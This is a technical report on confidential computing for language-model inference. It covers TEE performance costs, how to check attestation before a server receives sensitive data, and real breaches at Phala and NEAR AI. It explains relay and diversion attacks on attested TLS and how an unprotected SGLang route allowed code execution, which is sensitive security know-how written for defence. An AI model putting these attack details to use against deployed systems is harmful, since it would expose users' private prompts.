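All the vendors would benefit from publishing low figures, so the very high ones from Phala and Tinfoil are more credible. The lowest figures come from favourable settings, and a buyer should ask whether its own software runs under similar ones.

A language model answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step depends on the one before. Throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users.

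| Study | Hardware, all with Intel TDX | Models and software | Method | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Several models on SGLang and vLLM; Megatron for training | Same host and disks; five repeats for the main figures, single runs for most others | About 1–3% less throughput when well configured; 30–40% less with stock settings; training about 10–13% slower |
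| Yin and Wang | One B300 for the serving tests | Qwen and Gemma models on vLLM | Mostly single runs | 13–27% less throughput under heavy load; cache restore takes 131% longer |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B on patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once, two prompt lengths | 1–7.5% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | One and eight B300s; H200s | Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 on three serving programs | Mostly one run per setting | From about 1% to 118% more time between tokens; training throughput 18–32% lower |
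| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fixed request rates, then fixed numbers of simultaneous requests | 15–17.5% less throughput at fixed rates; first token arrives 22–28% later |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B on TensorRT-LLM | Batches of 1 to 64 requests | 35–74% more time between tokens |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate by dividing the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. Dividing by the unprotected throughput instead gives 15% and 17.5%, which are easier to compare with the other studies.

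### Why the figures differ

Software makes the largest difference to performance in confidential mode. After each decoding step, the GPU sends the chosen token back to the CPU. Serving programs normally prepare the next step while this copy happens. In confidential mode, requesting the copy blocks the program until the copy has finished, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid measured this on unmodified SGLang running Qwen3-8B. With 64 requests at once, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and throughput fell by 39%.

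NVIDIA's patches for SGLang move the wait to a separate thread. With these patches, Asad and Grunseid measured less than 1% overhead on one GPU, but with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Version differences probably also explain much of the gap between the results for TensorRT-LLM, another serving program. Verma and Drean measured about 1% with a recent version that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode, while Schambach and colleagues used a much older version with a smaller model.

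The slowdown also depends on the server's load, because confidential mode adds a fixed overhead to each step, which is a smaller share of the total when the step does more work. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard vLLM and found that the time between tokens rose by 118% for a single short request, but by 49% for 32 long ones. The overhead can also have little effect when the server has time to spare. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived at a fixed 1.19 per second.

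On patched software, the performance loss can instead grow with the load. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss on eight B200s with up to eight simultaneous requests, but a 5.4% loss with 64. The patches had removed most of the fixed overhead, and the remaining overhead came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which takes up more of each step as the load grows.

A fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the runtime on faster hardware. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the same workload lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 computed faster, but its encrypted path to the CPU was no faster.

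The 131% rise comes from a task that depends almost entirely on this path. A server can move part of its KV cache to the CPU's memory and restore it when a user returns. When Yin and Wang restored 1.1 GiB for each request, confidential mode raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. In a separate test, it cut the transfer speed of a single connection from 55 to 11 GB/s.

GPUs exchange a lot of data during training, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training overhead to encrypting this traffic. Their 10–13% figure covers two runs and excludes a third, which used 8-bit numbers and took 24% longer. Verma and Drean measured performance losses of 18–21% when training all of a model's weights, and 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. LoRA needs less computation per step, so the overhead makes up a larger share of each step.

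The studies differ on how much of the slowdown in GPU-to-GPU communication is due to encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth when four GPUs combined their results. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which does not encrypt the links. Encryption therefore can't explain most of the delay on Blackwell. Confidential mode also disables a Blackwell feature that lets the switches add up results for the GPUs, because the switches no longer have access to the data.

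### The cost of one decoding step

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates one decoding step of a 36-layer model for eight requests. Each step needs about 181 kernel launches, which are commands from the CPU to run a function, called a kernel, on the GPU. One launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds longer than the 3.45 it took in normal mode.

For the whole step, this predicts 181 × 12 = 2,172 extra microseconds. The measured time rose by 3,714 microseconds, from 2,644 to 6,358, so the launches account for about 58% of the increase and roughly 1,540 microseconds remain unexplained. The launches alone would make the step take 1.82 times as long, compared with the measured ratio of 2.41.

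The paper attributes the whole increase in the single-GPU test to the launches, which would require about 20.5 extra microseconds per launch. It does not explain the gap between that figure and 12 microseconds, though it calls 12 a minimum and reports about 31 per launch on a machine with eight GPUs in one partition.

Part of the remainder may come from lost overlap between CPU and GPU work. In normal mode, the CPU can issue most launches while the GPU is still busy with earlier ones. If confidential mode prevented this completely, the full launch time of 181 × 15.7 microseconds would be added to the GPU's work, for a total of about 5,430 microseconds. That is still more than 900 microseconds below the measured time. The paper does not test this explanation.

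A CUDA graph removes most of the slowdown from confidential mode. It records the whole series of launches once, and the CPU then replays it with a single command. With the entire step in one graph, the GPU does the same arithmetic, but the CPU sends one encrypted command instead of 181. The step took 2,500 microseconds in normal mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, a ratio of 1.04.

Real serving programs don't get that close. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so Asad and Grunseid estimate that it makes about 185 launches per step even with graphs on. At 12 microseconds each, those launches come to 2.2 milliseconds. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds per step, so multiplying the number of launches by the time for each fits this case much better than it fits their own test program.

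Yin and Wang diagnosed vLLM's slowdown differently. Turning CUDA graphs off slowed their normal and confidential runs equally, so they ruled out kernel launches as the cause of the confidential slowdown. Their profiler traced 1.54 of the 1.56 extra seconds to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU. But combining some of these copies saved only about 1 of the 9 extra milliseconds per token, and reusing their buffers saved nothing. Changing the schedule helped much more. The two studies used different models and GPUs, and neither tested the other's explanation, so a company should measure the effect of each setting on its own workload.

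### Settings that recover speed

| Setting | Measured effect in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Put the whole decoding step in one CUDA graph | Slowdown falls from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in the test program | Asad and Grunseid |
| Leave vLLM's CUDA graphs on | Turning them off added 25–35 percentage points to the decoding overhead | Verma and Drean |
| Use SGLang with the patch that moves the token copy to another thread | Time per token falls from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as in normal mode | Asad and Grunseid |
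| Turn off asynchronous scheduling in vLLM | Throughput rises from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, against 4,522 in normal mode | Yin and Wang |
| The same setting, when restoring a KV cache | Time to first token falls from 935 to 413 ms, against 405 in normal mode | Yin and Wang |
| Move cache data to the CPU only after its second use | Time to first token falls from 1,615 to 544 ms on an RTX Pro 6000 | Yin and Wang |
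| Load the weights over several prepared connections at once | Loading a 120-billion-parameter model takes 8.4 seconds instead of 287 | Yin and Wang |
| Split the model over four GPUs instead of eight | Loss falls from about 3% to 1.5%, with 94% of the eight-GPU throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Transfer data from ordinary memory instead of pinned memory | Transfer speed rises from 4–11 to 15 GB/s | Verma and Drean |
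| Turn off speculative decoding | Overhead falls from about 70% to 21–26% on one GPU | Verma and Drean |

Some of these reverse the usual advice. Pinned memory is memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly, which is normally the fastest way to transfer data. In confidential mode the GPU can't read it directly, and transfers from pinned memory become slower than transfers from ordinary memory. Speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, usually saves time but adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. A company should compare total speed with and without it, because turning it off can lower the overhead without making the server faster.

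Asynchronous scheduling in vLLM prepares the next step while the previous token is still on its way to the CPU. Confidential mode removes the benefit, so Yin and Wang turned asynchronous scheduling off and recovered 57% of the lost throughput. They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the wait to another thread, much like the SGLang patch. With 512 requests at once, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, against 6,020 in normal mode. This recovered about half of the gap, although they say the patch recovers up to 92% of it. The patched server reached 92% of normal speed. They did not have time to repeat the test before returning the B300 machine.

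How a company splits a model across GPUs matters most with long documents. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and then combine their results. Asad and Grunseid found that with this method the loss grew from 9% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. With another model, they gave each GPU its own requests for the attention layers and spread only the expert layers across GPUs, and the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

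NVIDIA also recommends version 3.5.0 or later of OpenSSL, the library that encrypts the transfers on the CPU, because it uses newer processor instructions. The gain may be small, since transfers slowed by only 3.4% when Yin and Wang disabled the wider encryption instructions.

### How many GPUs the insurer needs

Suppose the insurer handles 5,000 claims in a ten-hour day, with 1,000 in the busiest hour. As before, each claim uses 30 seconds of model time. In a load test without confidential mode, one GPU handles 12 claims at once at this speed, or 1,440 an hour. These numbers are invented, but the losses below come from the benchmarks.

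| Assumed loss | Where the figure comes from | Claims per hour on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal mode | 1,440 |
| 6.5% | Worst of ten prompt and answer lengths on a B200 with patched SGLang | 1,346 |
| 11% | Long prompts, eight at once, on a B300 with standard vLLM | 1,282 |
| 17.5% | The larger model on an H100 | 1,188 |
| 39% | Standard SGLang on a B200 with 64 requests at once | 878 |

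The 11% case is closest to the insurer's work, because the insurer's prompts contain long medical documents and it rarely processes many claims at once. One GPU would then meet the peak with 28% to spare. Each claim would take about 34 seconds of model time instead of 30, which hardly matters when an employee assigns claims in batches.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for a single H100, so the insurer would plan for 1,150 to 1,250 claims an hour. One GPU can handle this if the loss stays near 11%. They found that their larger model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in normal mode. The insurer should therefore repeat its load test in confidential mode rather than just subtract a percentage from the old result.

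The insurer should choose a model that fits on one GPU and rent two GPUs, each in its own confidential VM with a full copy of the model. This avoids the overhead of traffic between GPUs and any reliance on the unverified fabric. The second copy should already be running, because loading a large model with default settings can take almost five minutes. If the 39% loss applied, the insurer would need two GPUs to handle the busiest hour and a third in case one failed.

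## Checking attestation before sending data

Before the insurer's agent sends a medical document to a rented model server, the server has to prove what it runs. RFC 9334, the attestation architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, divides the work of producing and checking this proof into roles, five of which matter here.

| Role | Task | In the insurer's case |
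|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The model server, meaning the confidential VM and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware, usually by certifying its signing key | Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The insurer for the VM's disk image, the chip makers for firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the other parties' statements | A program on the insurer's own hardware |
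| Relying party | Acts on the result | The agent |

The insurer's document system checks the agent's own machine in the same way before it hands over any claims.

*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes two ways to check attestation evidence. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which has a verifier check it. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier first, then presents the signed result to each relying party. This avoids repeated checks, but the result describes the machine as it was when the verifier checked it. They write for Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in confidential VMs, which uses the background-check model with the verifier built into the client.

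### The steps and how to test them

| Step | What gets through without it | How to find the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a nonce, a random number used only once | Old evidence from a machine that has since changed | Submit yesterday's evidence; look for repeated nonces in the log |
| 2. Collect evidence from both CPU and GPU | A protected VM with an unprotected GPU | Turn off confidential mode on a test GPU; look for log entries with only one report |
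| 3. Validate both certificate chains | Ordinary software that imitates a TEE | Submit a report signed with a home-made key |
| 4. Check firmware versions and revocation | Genuine chips with known holes, or with withdrawn certificates | Set the minimum above the test machine's version; look for old revocation lists |
| 5. Compare measurements with reference values | Any software at all, in a genuine TEE | Change one line of startup code and rebuild |
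| 6. Confirm that the two reports belong together | A GPU report from some other machine | Pair one test server's CPU report with another's GPU report |
| 7. Bind the evidence to the connection | A machine in the middle that passes on genuine evidence | Present one test connection's evidence in another |
| 8. Decide | Data sent despite a failed check | Stop the verifier; look for data sent without a recorded approval |
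| 9. Check again later | A machine that changed after it passed | Restart a test server with different software; look for overdue checks |

Nearly all of these tests give the verifier something it should reject. A verifier that lacks a check still accepts legitimate machines, so successful connections don't show whether a check is missing.

In Cocos AI's procedure, the client sends a nonce of 64 random bytes. The server creates a key pair for the connection, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and requests a report from the processor with the hash in a field called report data. Software in the VM can put any data in this field, and the processor signs it without interpreting it. The client computes the same hash and compares it with the one in the report. Nobody could have known the nonce in advance, so a match means the report is new.

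This check has failed in real products. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, used a hard-coded nonce, which allowed replay attacks by an attacker with full control of a monitored machine (Vulners, *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*). *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August advisory in which Cocos AI reported that its verifier could accept evidence with empty or missing report data on AMD machines. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. Tests should therefore cover missing values as well as wrong ones.

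On AMD hardware, the certificate chain helps the verifier check the firmware version, because the processor derives its signing key partly from that version. A chip with old firmware can't sign as if it were running newer firmware. The verifier also has to check the settings in the report, because a confidential VM in debug mode can have a valid signature and the right measurement while the operator reads its memory. A valid chain does not rule out a report forged with a stolen hardware key.

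A genuine TEE will attest to any software it runs, so the list of reference values determines what the verifier accepts. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its private cloud in a log, and its devices send data only to machines whose measurements match a logged build. Instead of publishing a log, the insurer can build its disk image twice on separate machines, compare the hashes, and sign its list of reference values.

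The list has to cover everything that affects what the machine does. Edgeless Systems sells software for running containers (packaged programs) in confidential VMs. In August 2026 it disclosed a flaw, scored at least 9.0, in its Contrast product. The policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted container image.

### Showing that the CPU and GPU belong together

A CPU report and a GPU report can both be genuine and fresh and still come from different machines. Putting the same nonce in both doesn't rule this out, because an operator could pass the nonce to a GPU in another machine.

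The VM is in a better position to check because its driver already has an encrypted session with the attached GPU. Approved software in the VM can fetch the GPU's report over that session and include a hash of it in the CPU's report data. The CPU's signature then covers both reports, and the VM's measurement identifies the software that collected them. If the measurement is not on the approved list, the hash proves little, because unknown software could have fetched the GPU report from anywhere.

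The verifier needs to be able to check evidence from both the CPU vendor and the GPU vendor. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* examined joint attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, using verifier services from Intel and NVIDIA.

An older fault shows the risk of checking two facts without checking that they belong together. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes the fault in Constellation, an earlier Edgeless product. Constellation used a TPM, a component that records hashes of the software a machine starts. Constellation tied the machine's public key to the TPM but not to the recorded hashes, so an insider at the cloud provider could have added their own machine to a customer's cluster. Edgeless fixed this in version 2.5.2.

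### Diversion: genuine evidence from the wrong server

TLS 1.3 begins with a handshake in which the client and server each send a temporary public value. Each combines the other's value with a secret of its own, and both arrive at a shared secret that a listener cannot compute. The server then sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Both sides use the shared secret and the messages to derive one set of keys for the rest of the handshake and another for the application's data.

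Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal, that send evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. Evidence ties the server's key to the software the server runs, but without a certificate tying that key to a name, the client no longer learns whose server it is.

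An attacker who controls the network can then redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This diversion attack does no obvious harm if the other TEE is secure, but an attacker who has broken into just one TEE, perhaps on a machine in their own office, can redirect other people's connections to it. Companies that use the same published disk image are especially exposed because their servers all have the same measurement.

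The remedy is to check the server's certified identity as well as its attestation evidence. A company could also accept only particular chips, but a cloud operator may move the company's VMs between machines. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues also lists how to obtain trustworthy chip identifiers as an open question. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to, so that a client can refuse hardware outside the data centres it trusts.

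### Relay: seven ways to bind evidence, and why they failed

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and the server. The client receives genuine attestation evidence from the right server but encrypts its data to the attacker's machine. Checking the server's name may not prevent this, because the evidence may not be securely tied to the encrypted session.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined designs that deliver evidence during the handshake in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026). They modelled seven choices of what to put in the report data and analysed each with ProVerif, a tool that searches an idealised version of a protocol for attacks. The model already included a fix for diversion, so any attack ProVerif found was a separate problem.

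| Method | Content of the report data | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in its earlier design |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | None named |
| 3 | An early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None named |
| 4 | The server's public key | None named |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code, Meta's updated design |
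| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

Miladinovic and colleagues report that none of the seven implementations prevented relay or reached even the first of their three levels of binding. The levels are binding to the shared secret, to the client's handshake key, and to the key that encrypts the client's application data. The third level matters most because that key protects the medical documents.

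A nonce shows only that the evidence is new, and an attacker can pass the nonce to the real server. In an ordinary first connection, anyone who sees the client's opening message can compute the early exporter. Including the server's public key does add protection, because an attacker must have obtained the matching private key to sign the handshake. Method 1 can be attacked without the private key, which makes Meta's earlier design weaker than the others in this respect.

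Much of the disagreement is about whether that private key could realistically leak. Miladinovic and colleagues concede the flaw but say their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. Ionuț Mihalcea raised a similar objection in March 2026, according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, asking why the analysis considered a leak of this key and not others. An attacker who can read the VM's memory might well take the connection's own keys too, and then no binding would help.

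Sardar answered that a key can leak in other ways, such as while another system delivers it to the VM. Better binding would help in that case, because the attacker would have the server's signing key but not the connection's secrets. The September draft also cites a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. That could make a private key guessable. This fault is a weaker argument for better binding, because the VM usually draws the connection's temporary secrets from the same source of randomness.

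The public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) showed no known exploitation in late March. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, which the September draft compares to the identical score for Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that leaked web servers' memory. However, attackers could exploit Heartbleed without a stolen key, unlike this flaw.

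### How the vendors replied

The team first told a vendor about the flaw in October 2025. By September 2026, according to the finders' draft, the position was as follows:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw publicly in February, published an advisory in March and two more, both critical, in August |
| Edgeless Contrast | Published a relay advisory in July; the finders still consider it vulnerable |
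| Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp | Moved from method 1 to method 6; the finders still consider it vulnerable |
| Privasys, which makes attested TLS libraries | Published seven advisories in September and moved its main libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | Archived in July |

Cocos AI planned first to tie the evidence to the handshake through the server's signature, as those who found the flaw had proposed, and then to look into attestation after the handshake. The first change would reach the second level of binding. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a competing design, but the formal analysis supports the argument.

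Meta's case should worry buyers who rely on audits. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) note in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the earlier design extensively, but without formal methods, and missed the relay flaw. A buyer can ask a vendor which value ties the attestation evidence to the connection, and whether anyone has formally modelled the protocol.

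### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers who found the weakness recommend waiting until the handshake is complete before attesting. Both ends can then compute a session value, called an exporter, from secrets that only they share. The client sends a nonce, and the server requests evidence containing a hash of the nonce and the exporter. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the real server. The two sessions have different exporters, so the server's evidence doesn't match the client's session, even if the attacker holds the server's signing key.

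Checking attestation first adds an exchange before the first real message, and the application has to hold its data back until the check passes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a system for services whose code a company can't change. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary public value came from inside the protected VM, and blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

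Attestation during the handshake still has supporters. In *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*, Sheffer (2026) proposes binding the evidence to a hash of the opening messages from both sides. These messages include both sides' temporary public values, so the hash differs for each connection. An attacker may copy the messages but doesn't know the secrets behind the public values. Sheffer argues that this resists relay as well as an exporter does. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues reject this claim because the hash includes no shared secret.

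Sheffer's argument is plausible if the TEE itself runs TLS and computes the hash. If other software can give the TEE a hash to sign, much of the protection is lost. According to the proposal, further guarantees, such as a key that never leaves the TEE, have to come from the platform or the TLS software.

The IETF's working group on attested TLS (SEAT) has not yet chosen a protocol. Its charter, in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that works with TLS 1.3, keeps ordinary server authentication, and allows fresh evidence for each connection. Keeping server authentication would address diversion. The group may not change TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys, and it is supposed to involve researchers in formal analysis during the work. At the March meeting, the chairs said the group must adopt a document on use cases before it compares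 solutions. It had done so by late October, but both rival protocols were still individual proposals. A company buying attested TLS in 2026 therefore gets a vendor's own design.

### Checking again

A server can pass the check and later run different software, so the relying party should repeat the check after every reconnection or restart, and whenever somebody changes the approved list. Long connections also need a time limit.

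Sheffer notes that TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate itself again within an open connection. The simplest workaround is to open a new connection, check it, and only then close the old one. Attestation after the handshake allows repeated checks on the same connection, but at the March meeting Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that the mechanism behind the leading proposal does not tie successive attestations to one another, so a different device could answer each check. To detect such a switch, a client needs the evidence to include an identifier for the machine or VM that stays the same between checks.

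### Who should run the verifier

| Question | Own verifier | Chip maker's service | Cloud provider's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the customer trust? | Its own staff, and the chip makers for certificates | The chip maker, for both its hardware and an online service | The operator that the TEE was supposed to exclude |
| What happens in an outage? | Checks continue with stored certificates and revocation lists until these expire | New checks stop; earlier signed results last until they expire | The same, possibly while the provider's machines are also failing |
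| Who handles different report formats? | The customer | The chip maker for its own products, and sometimes for others | The provider, which may return only a summary |

The cloud provider's own attestation service is the easiest to set up but requires the most trust in the provider. The provider can also help produce the evidence. Microsoft's Azure gives confidential VMs a virtual TPM, and Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, asks who owns the secret behind the TPM's main key and who signs that key. If the provider owns the secret or signs the key, the TPM's evidence is no more trustworthy than the provider.

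An outside verifier also learns when its customers connect and what software they run. A company can avoid this by running its own verifier, which it then has to maintain. Each attestation format can also be checked incorrectly in its own way. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two different critical flaws, one in its Intel checks and one in its AMD checks. The IETF is working on a common wrapper for attestation messages, listed in its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. A wrapper makes reports easier to transport, but a verifier still has to interpret the contents of each one.

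Whichever verifier a company chooses, it should not send data when that verifier is unavailable. The operator of a rented machine controls the network, and could cause an outage to skip the check if engineers added a setting that lets work continue without the verifier.

### One pass and one refusal

The insurer runs two copies of its verifier on its own hardware. They store the chip makers' revocation lists and refuse all evidence if the newest list is more than a day old. Each of its two model servers has an Intel TDX VM and one NVIDIA GPU. The agent sets up a TLS connection to each server, checks the name in the certificate, and asks for evidence with a new nonce. The verifier logs these results:

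| Check | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate name | Correct | Correct |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| Intel and NVIDIA certificate chains | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked |
| Firmware and debug settings | Accepted | Accepted |
| VM measurement | 9f3c…, on the approved list | 41d7…, not on the list |
| Hash of the GPU report | Matches | Matches, but unapproved software collected the report |
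| Session exporter | Matches | Matches |
| Decision | Send | Refuse |

The agent sends its claims to the first server, which can handle the busiest hour on its own. The agent sends nothing to the second server, although that server's hardware is genuine and nobody is intercepting the connection.

The insurer can't work out from the refusal what changed, because a hash can't be turned back into software. The team looks through its recent builds and finds that an engineer had installed the scheduling patch that speeds up vLLM but hadn't submitted the new image for approval. A colleague reviews the patch, rebuilds the image on a separate machine and gets 41d7… again. The insurer adds that value to the approved list, and the second server passes on its next attempt, which uses a new nonce.

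If no build had matched, the insurer would have kept the server out of use and treated the case as possible tampering. Copying the unknown measurement from the log into the approved list as a shortcut would approve whatever software the server was running.

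## What a valid attestation does not prove

The insurer's first server passed every check because its measurement, 9f3c…, is on the approved list. The insurer now knows which program will receive its medical documents, but not what that program does with them. A program that copies every prompt to an outside log would pass the same checks if someone put its measurement on the list.

An approved model server can still log prompts where the operator can read them, mix one user's cached data into another's answer, load a different model from the one the customer chose, or send data to an outside address. A dishonest provider could build in any of these on purpose, but most of the 2026 cases seem to have been caused by a bug or a careless setting.

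### Checks that passed when they should not have

In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Daniel Kang's research group audited six TEE-based systems for running models and identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples in which a customer's verification could pass without any evidence that the service had done the work the customer approved.

A valid attestation may not prove which model is running. Servers often load a model's weights from a separate disk after they start, so the measurement covers the serving program but not the weights, unless the program also checks their hash. A provider could attest the right program and run a smaller, cheaper model on it. An insurer using the model to answer questions about what its policies cover would then get different answers, with no error message.

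In another example, the verification did not cover the generation settings, which control things like how randomly the model picks each token and how long an answer can be. In the last example, nothing showed that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference. The insurer fixes this by including a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's evidence.

A correct answer doesn't rule out a leak either. Kang points out that an approved application could return the right response while logging the prompt to the untrusted host.

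Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several pre-launch vulnerabilities that broke the privacy model of Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, all of which Meta has patched. The firm warns that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. If a program reads a settings file that the measurement leaves out, the operator can edit the file to turn on logging without changing the attestation evidence.

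### How an attacker read requests at Phala

Phala sells inference that runs only on TEE hardware. In November 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had been able to read customers' inference requests, although the hardware had worked as designed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) attributes the breach to a server running in a developer bypass mode and to Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE and gave the attacker a way in.

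Engineers use bypass modes to test software without the full set of security checks. The processor can't distinguish a test from live service, so it isolates and measures whatever configuration it receives. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

Bait that Dragos planted in prompts seems to have exposed the breach. Miller writes that the three providers OpenRouter removed were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. If so, Phala learned of the theft only when Dragos reported it. TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one among the three removed is more than their share of traffic would predict, though three is a very small sample.

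In the largest of the three thefts, the attackers also obtained requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), so they were probably copying traffic where it first arrived. A TEE further along the path would not have protected prompts that reached that entry point unencrypted, whichever company operated it.

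The most visible change afterwards was that OpenRouter, which had supplied most of Phala's traffic, stopped sending any after 11 November. In the month up to that date, it had sent between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day.

People outside Phala had seen warning signs. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* found that every model in Phala's own range started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. The setting that allowed this was in a startup script covered by the measurement, so the evidence was accurate and anyone who read the script could see that remote login was enabled. A client that compared only hashes would still have accepted the evidence. This may not have been the same fault as the one in November.

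An earlier incident at Phala, in June, also left the hardware and attestation intact. According to Phala's report, a bug in its cloud interface let an attacker save a new startup script on customers' machines. Saving the script restarted the machine, which then ran the script and exposed the machine's secrets. Customers who used Phala's blockchain-based key service were safe because the bug couldn't reach it.

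### An attack inside the TEE at NEAR AI

At NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference, the fault was in code inside the TEE. An attacker exploited SGLang, the program that served the models, to run code on one inference server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 older agents that ran outside any TEE.

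In Miller's account of the attack, data sent to SGLang's route for updating a model's weights can end up running as code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect the route, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach one of these unprotected routes.

A measurement usually describes the software that loaded at startup. If an attacker later injects code into a running program, the measurement doesn't change, so a client that requests new evidence during the attack would probably receive the same approved values as before. Repeated attestation can reveal a restart with different software, but it is a poor way to detect this kind of attack.

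### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | A measurement comes from particular source code | What that code does |
| Public log of approved software | The software a user's data goes to is on public record | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Open serving code | Whether the code logs or exports prompts | Whether anyone looks closely enough |
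| Tracking of user data (GIFT) | One user's data stays out of another's answer, even if an attacker controls the serving program | Wrong results, side channels, and faults in the tracker |
| Formal proof (Confine) | Particular leaks cannot happen in any run the proof covers | Large models, standard serving programs, and leaks the specification omits |

The rows partly build on one another. Reading source code is of little use to a customer who can't connect it to the measurement, and a formal proof holds only for the exact program analysed.

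### Letting outsiders inspect the software

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and so the same hash. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they include the current time or download the newest version of a library. The insurer can check whether its own disk image is reproducible, but a customer of a hosted service can check only if the provider makes it possible.

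Venice resells private inference and sends encrypted requests through a gateway that Phala runs. In August, Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) verified the chain of attestations as far as the second machine. It also found that the gateway ran a development image and compiled its code at startup, using a cache that persisted between restarts. Customers had no fixed program file whose hash they could compare, so the evidence couldn't establish exactly which code was decrypting the prompts.

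Apple combines attestation with a public log of software builds for Private Cloud Compute. In a typical transparency log, the publisher can add entries but can't remove or change old ones unnoticed. A short hash covers all the entries, and anyone who kept an earlier hash can check that the log still contains the earlier entries. Because Apple's devices send data only to machines that run a logged build, Apple can't give one user's data to a special build without leaving a public record of that build. Apple also provides a virtual research environment where outsiders can run and study the software.

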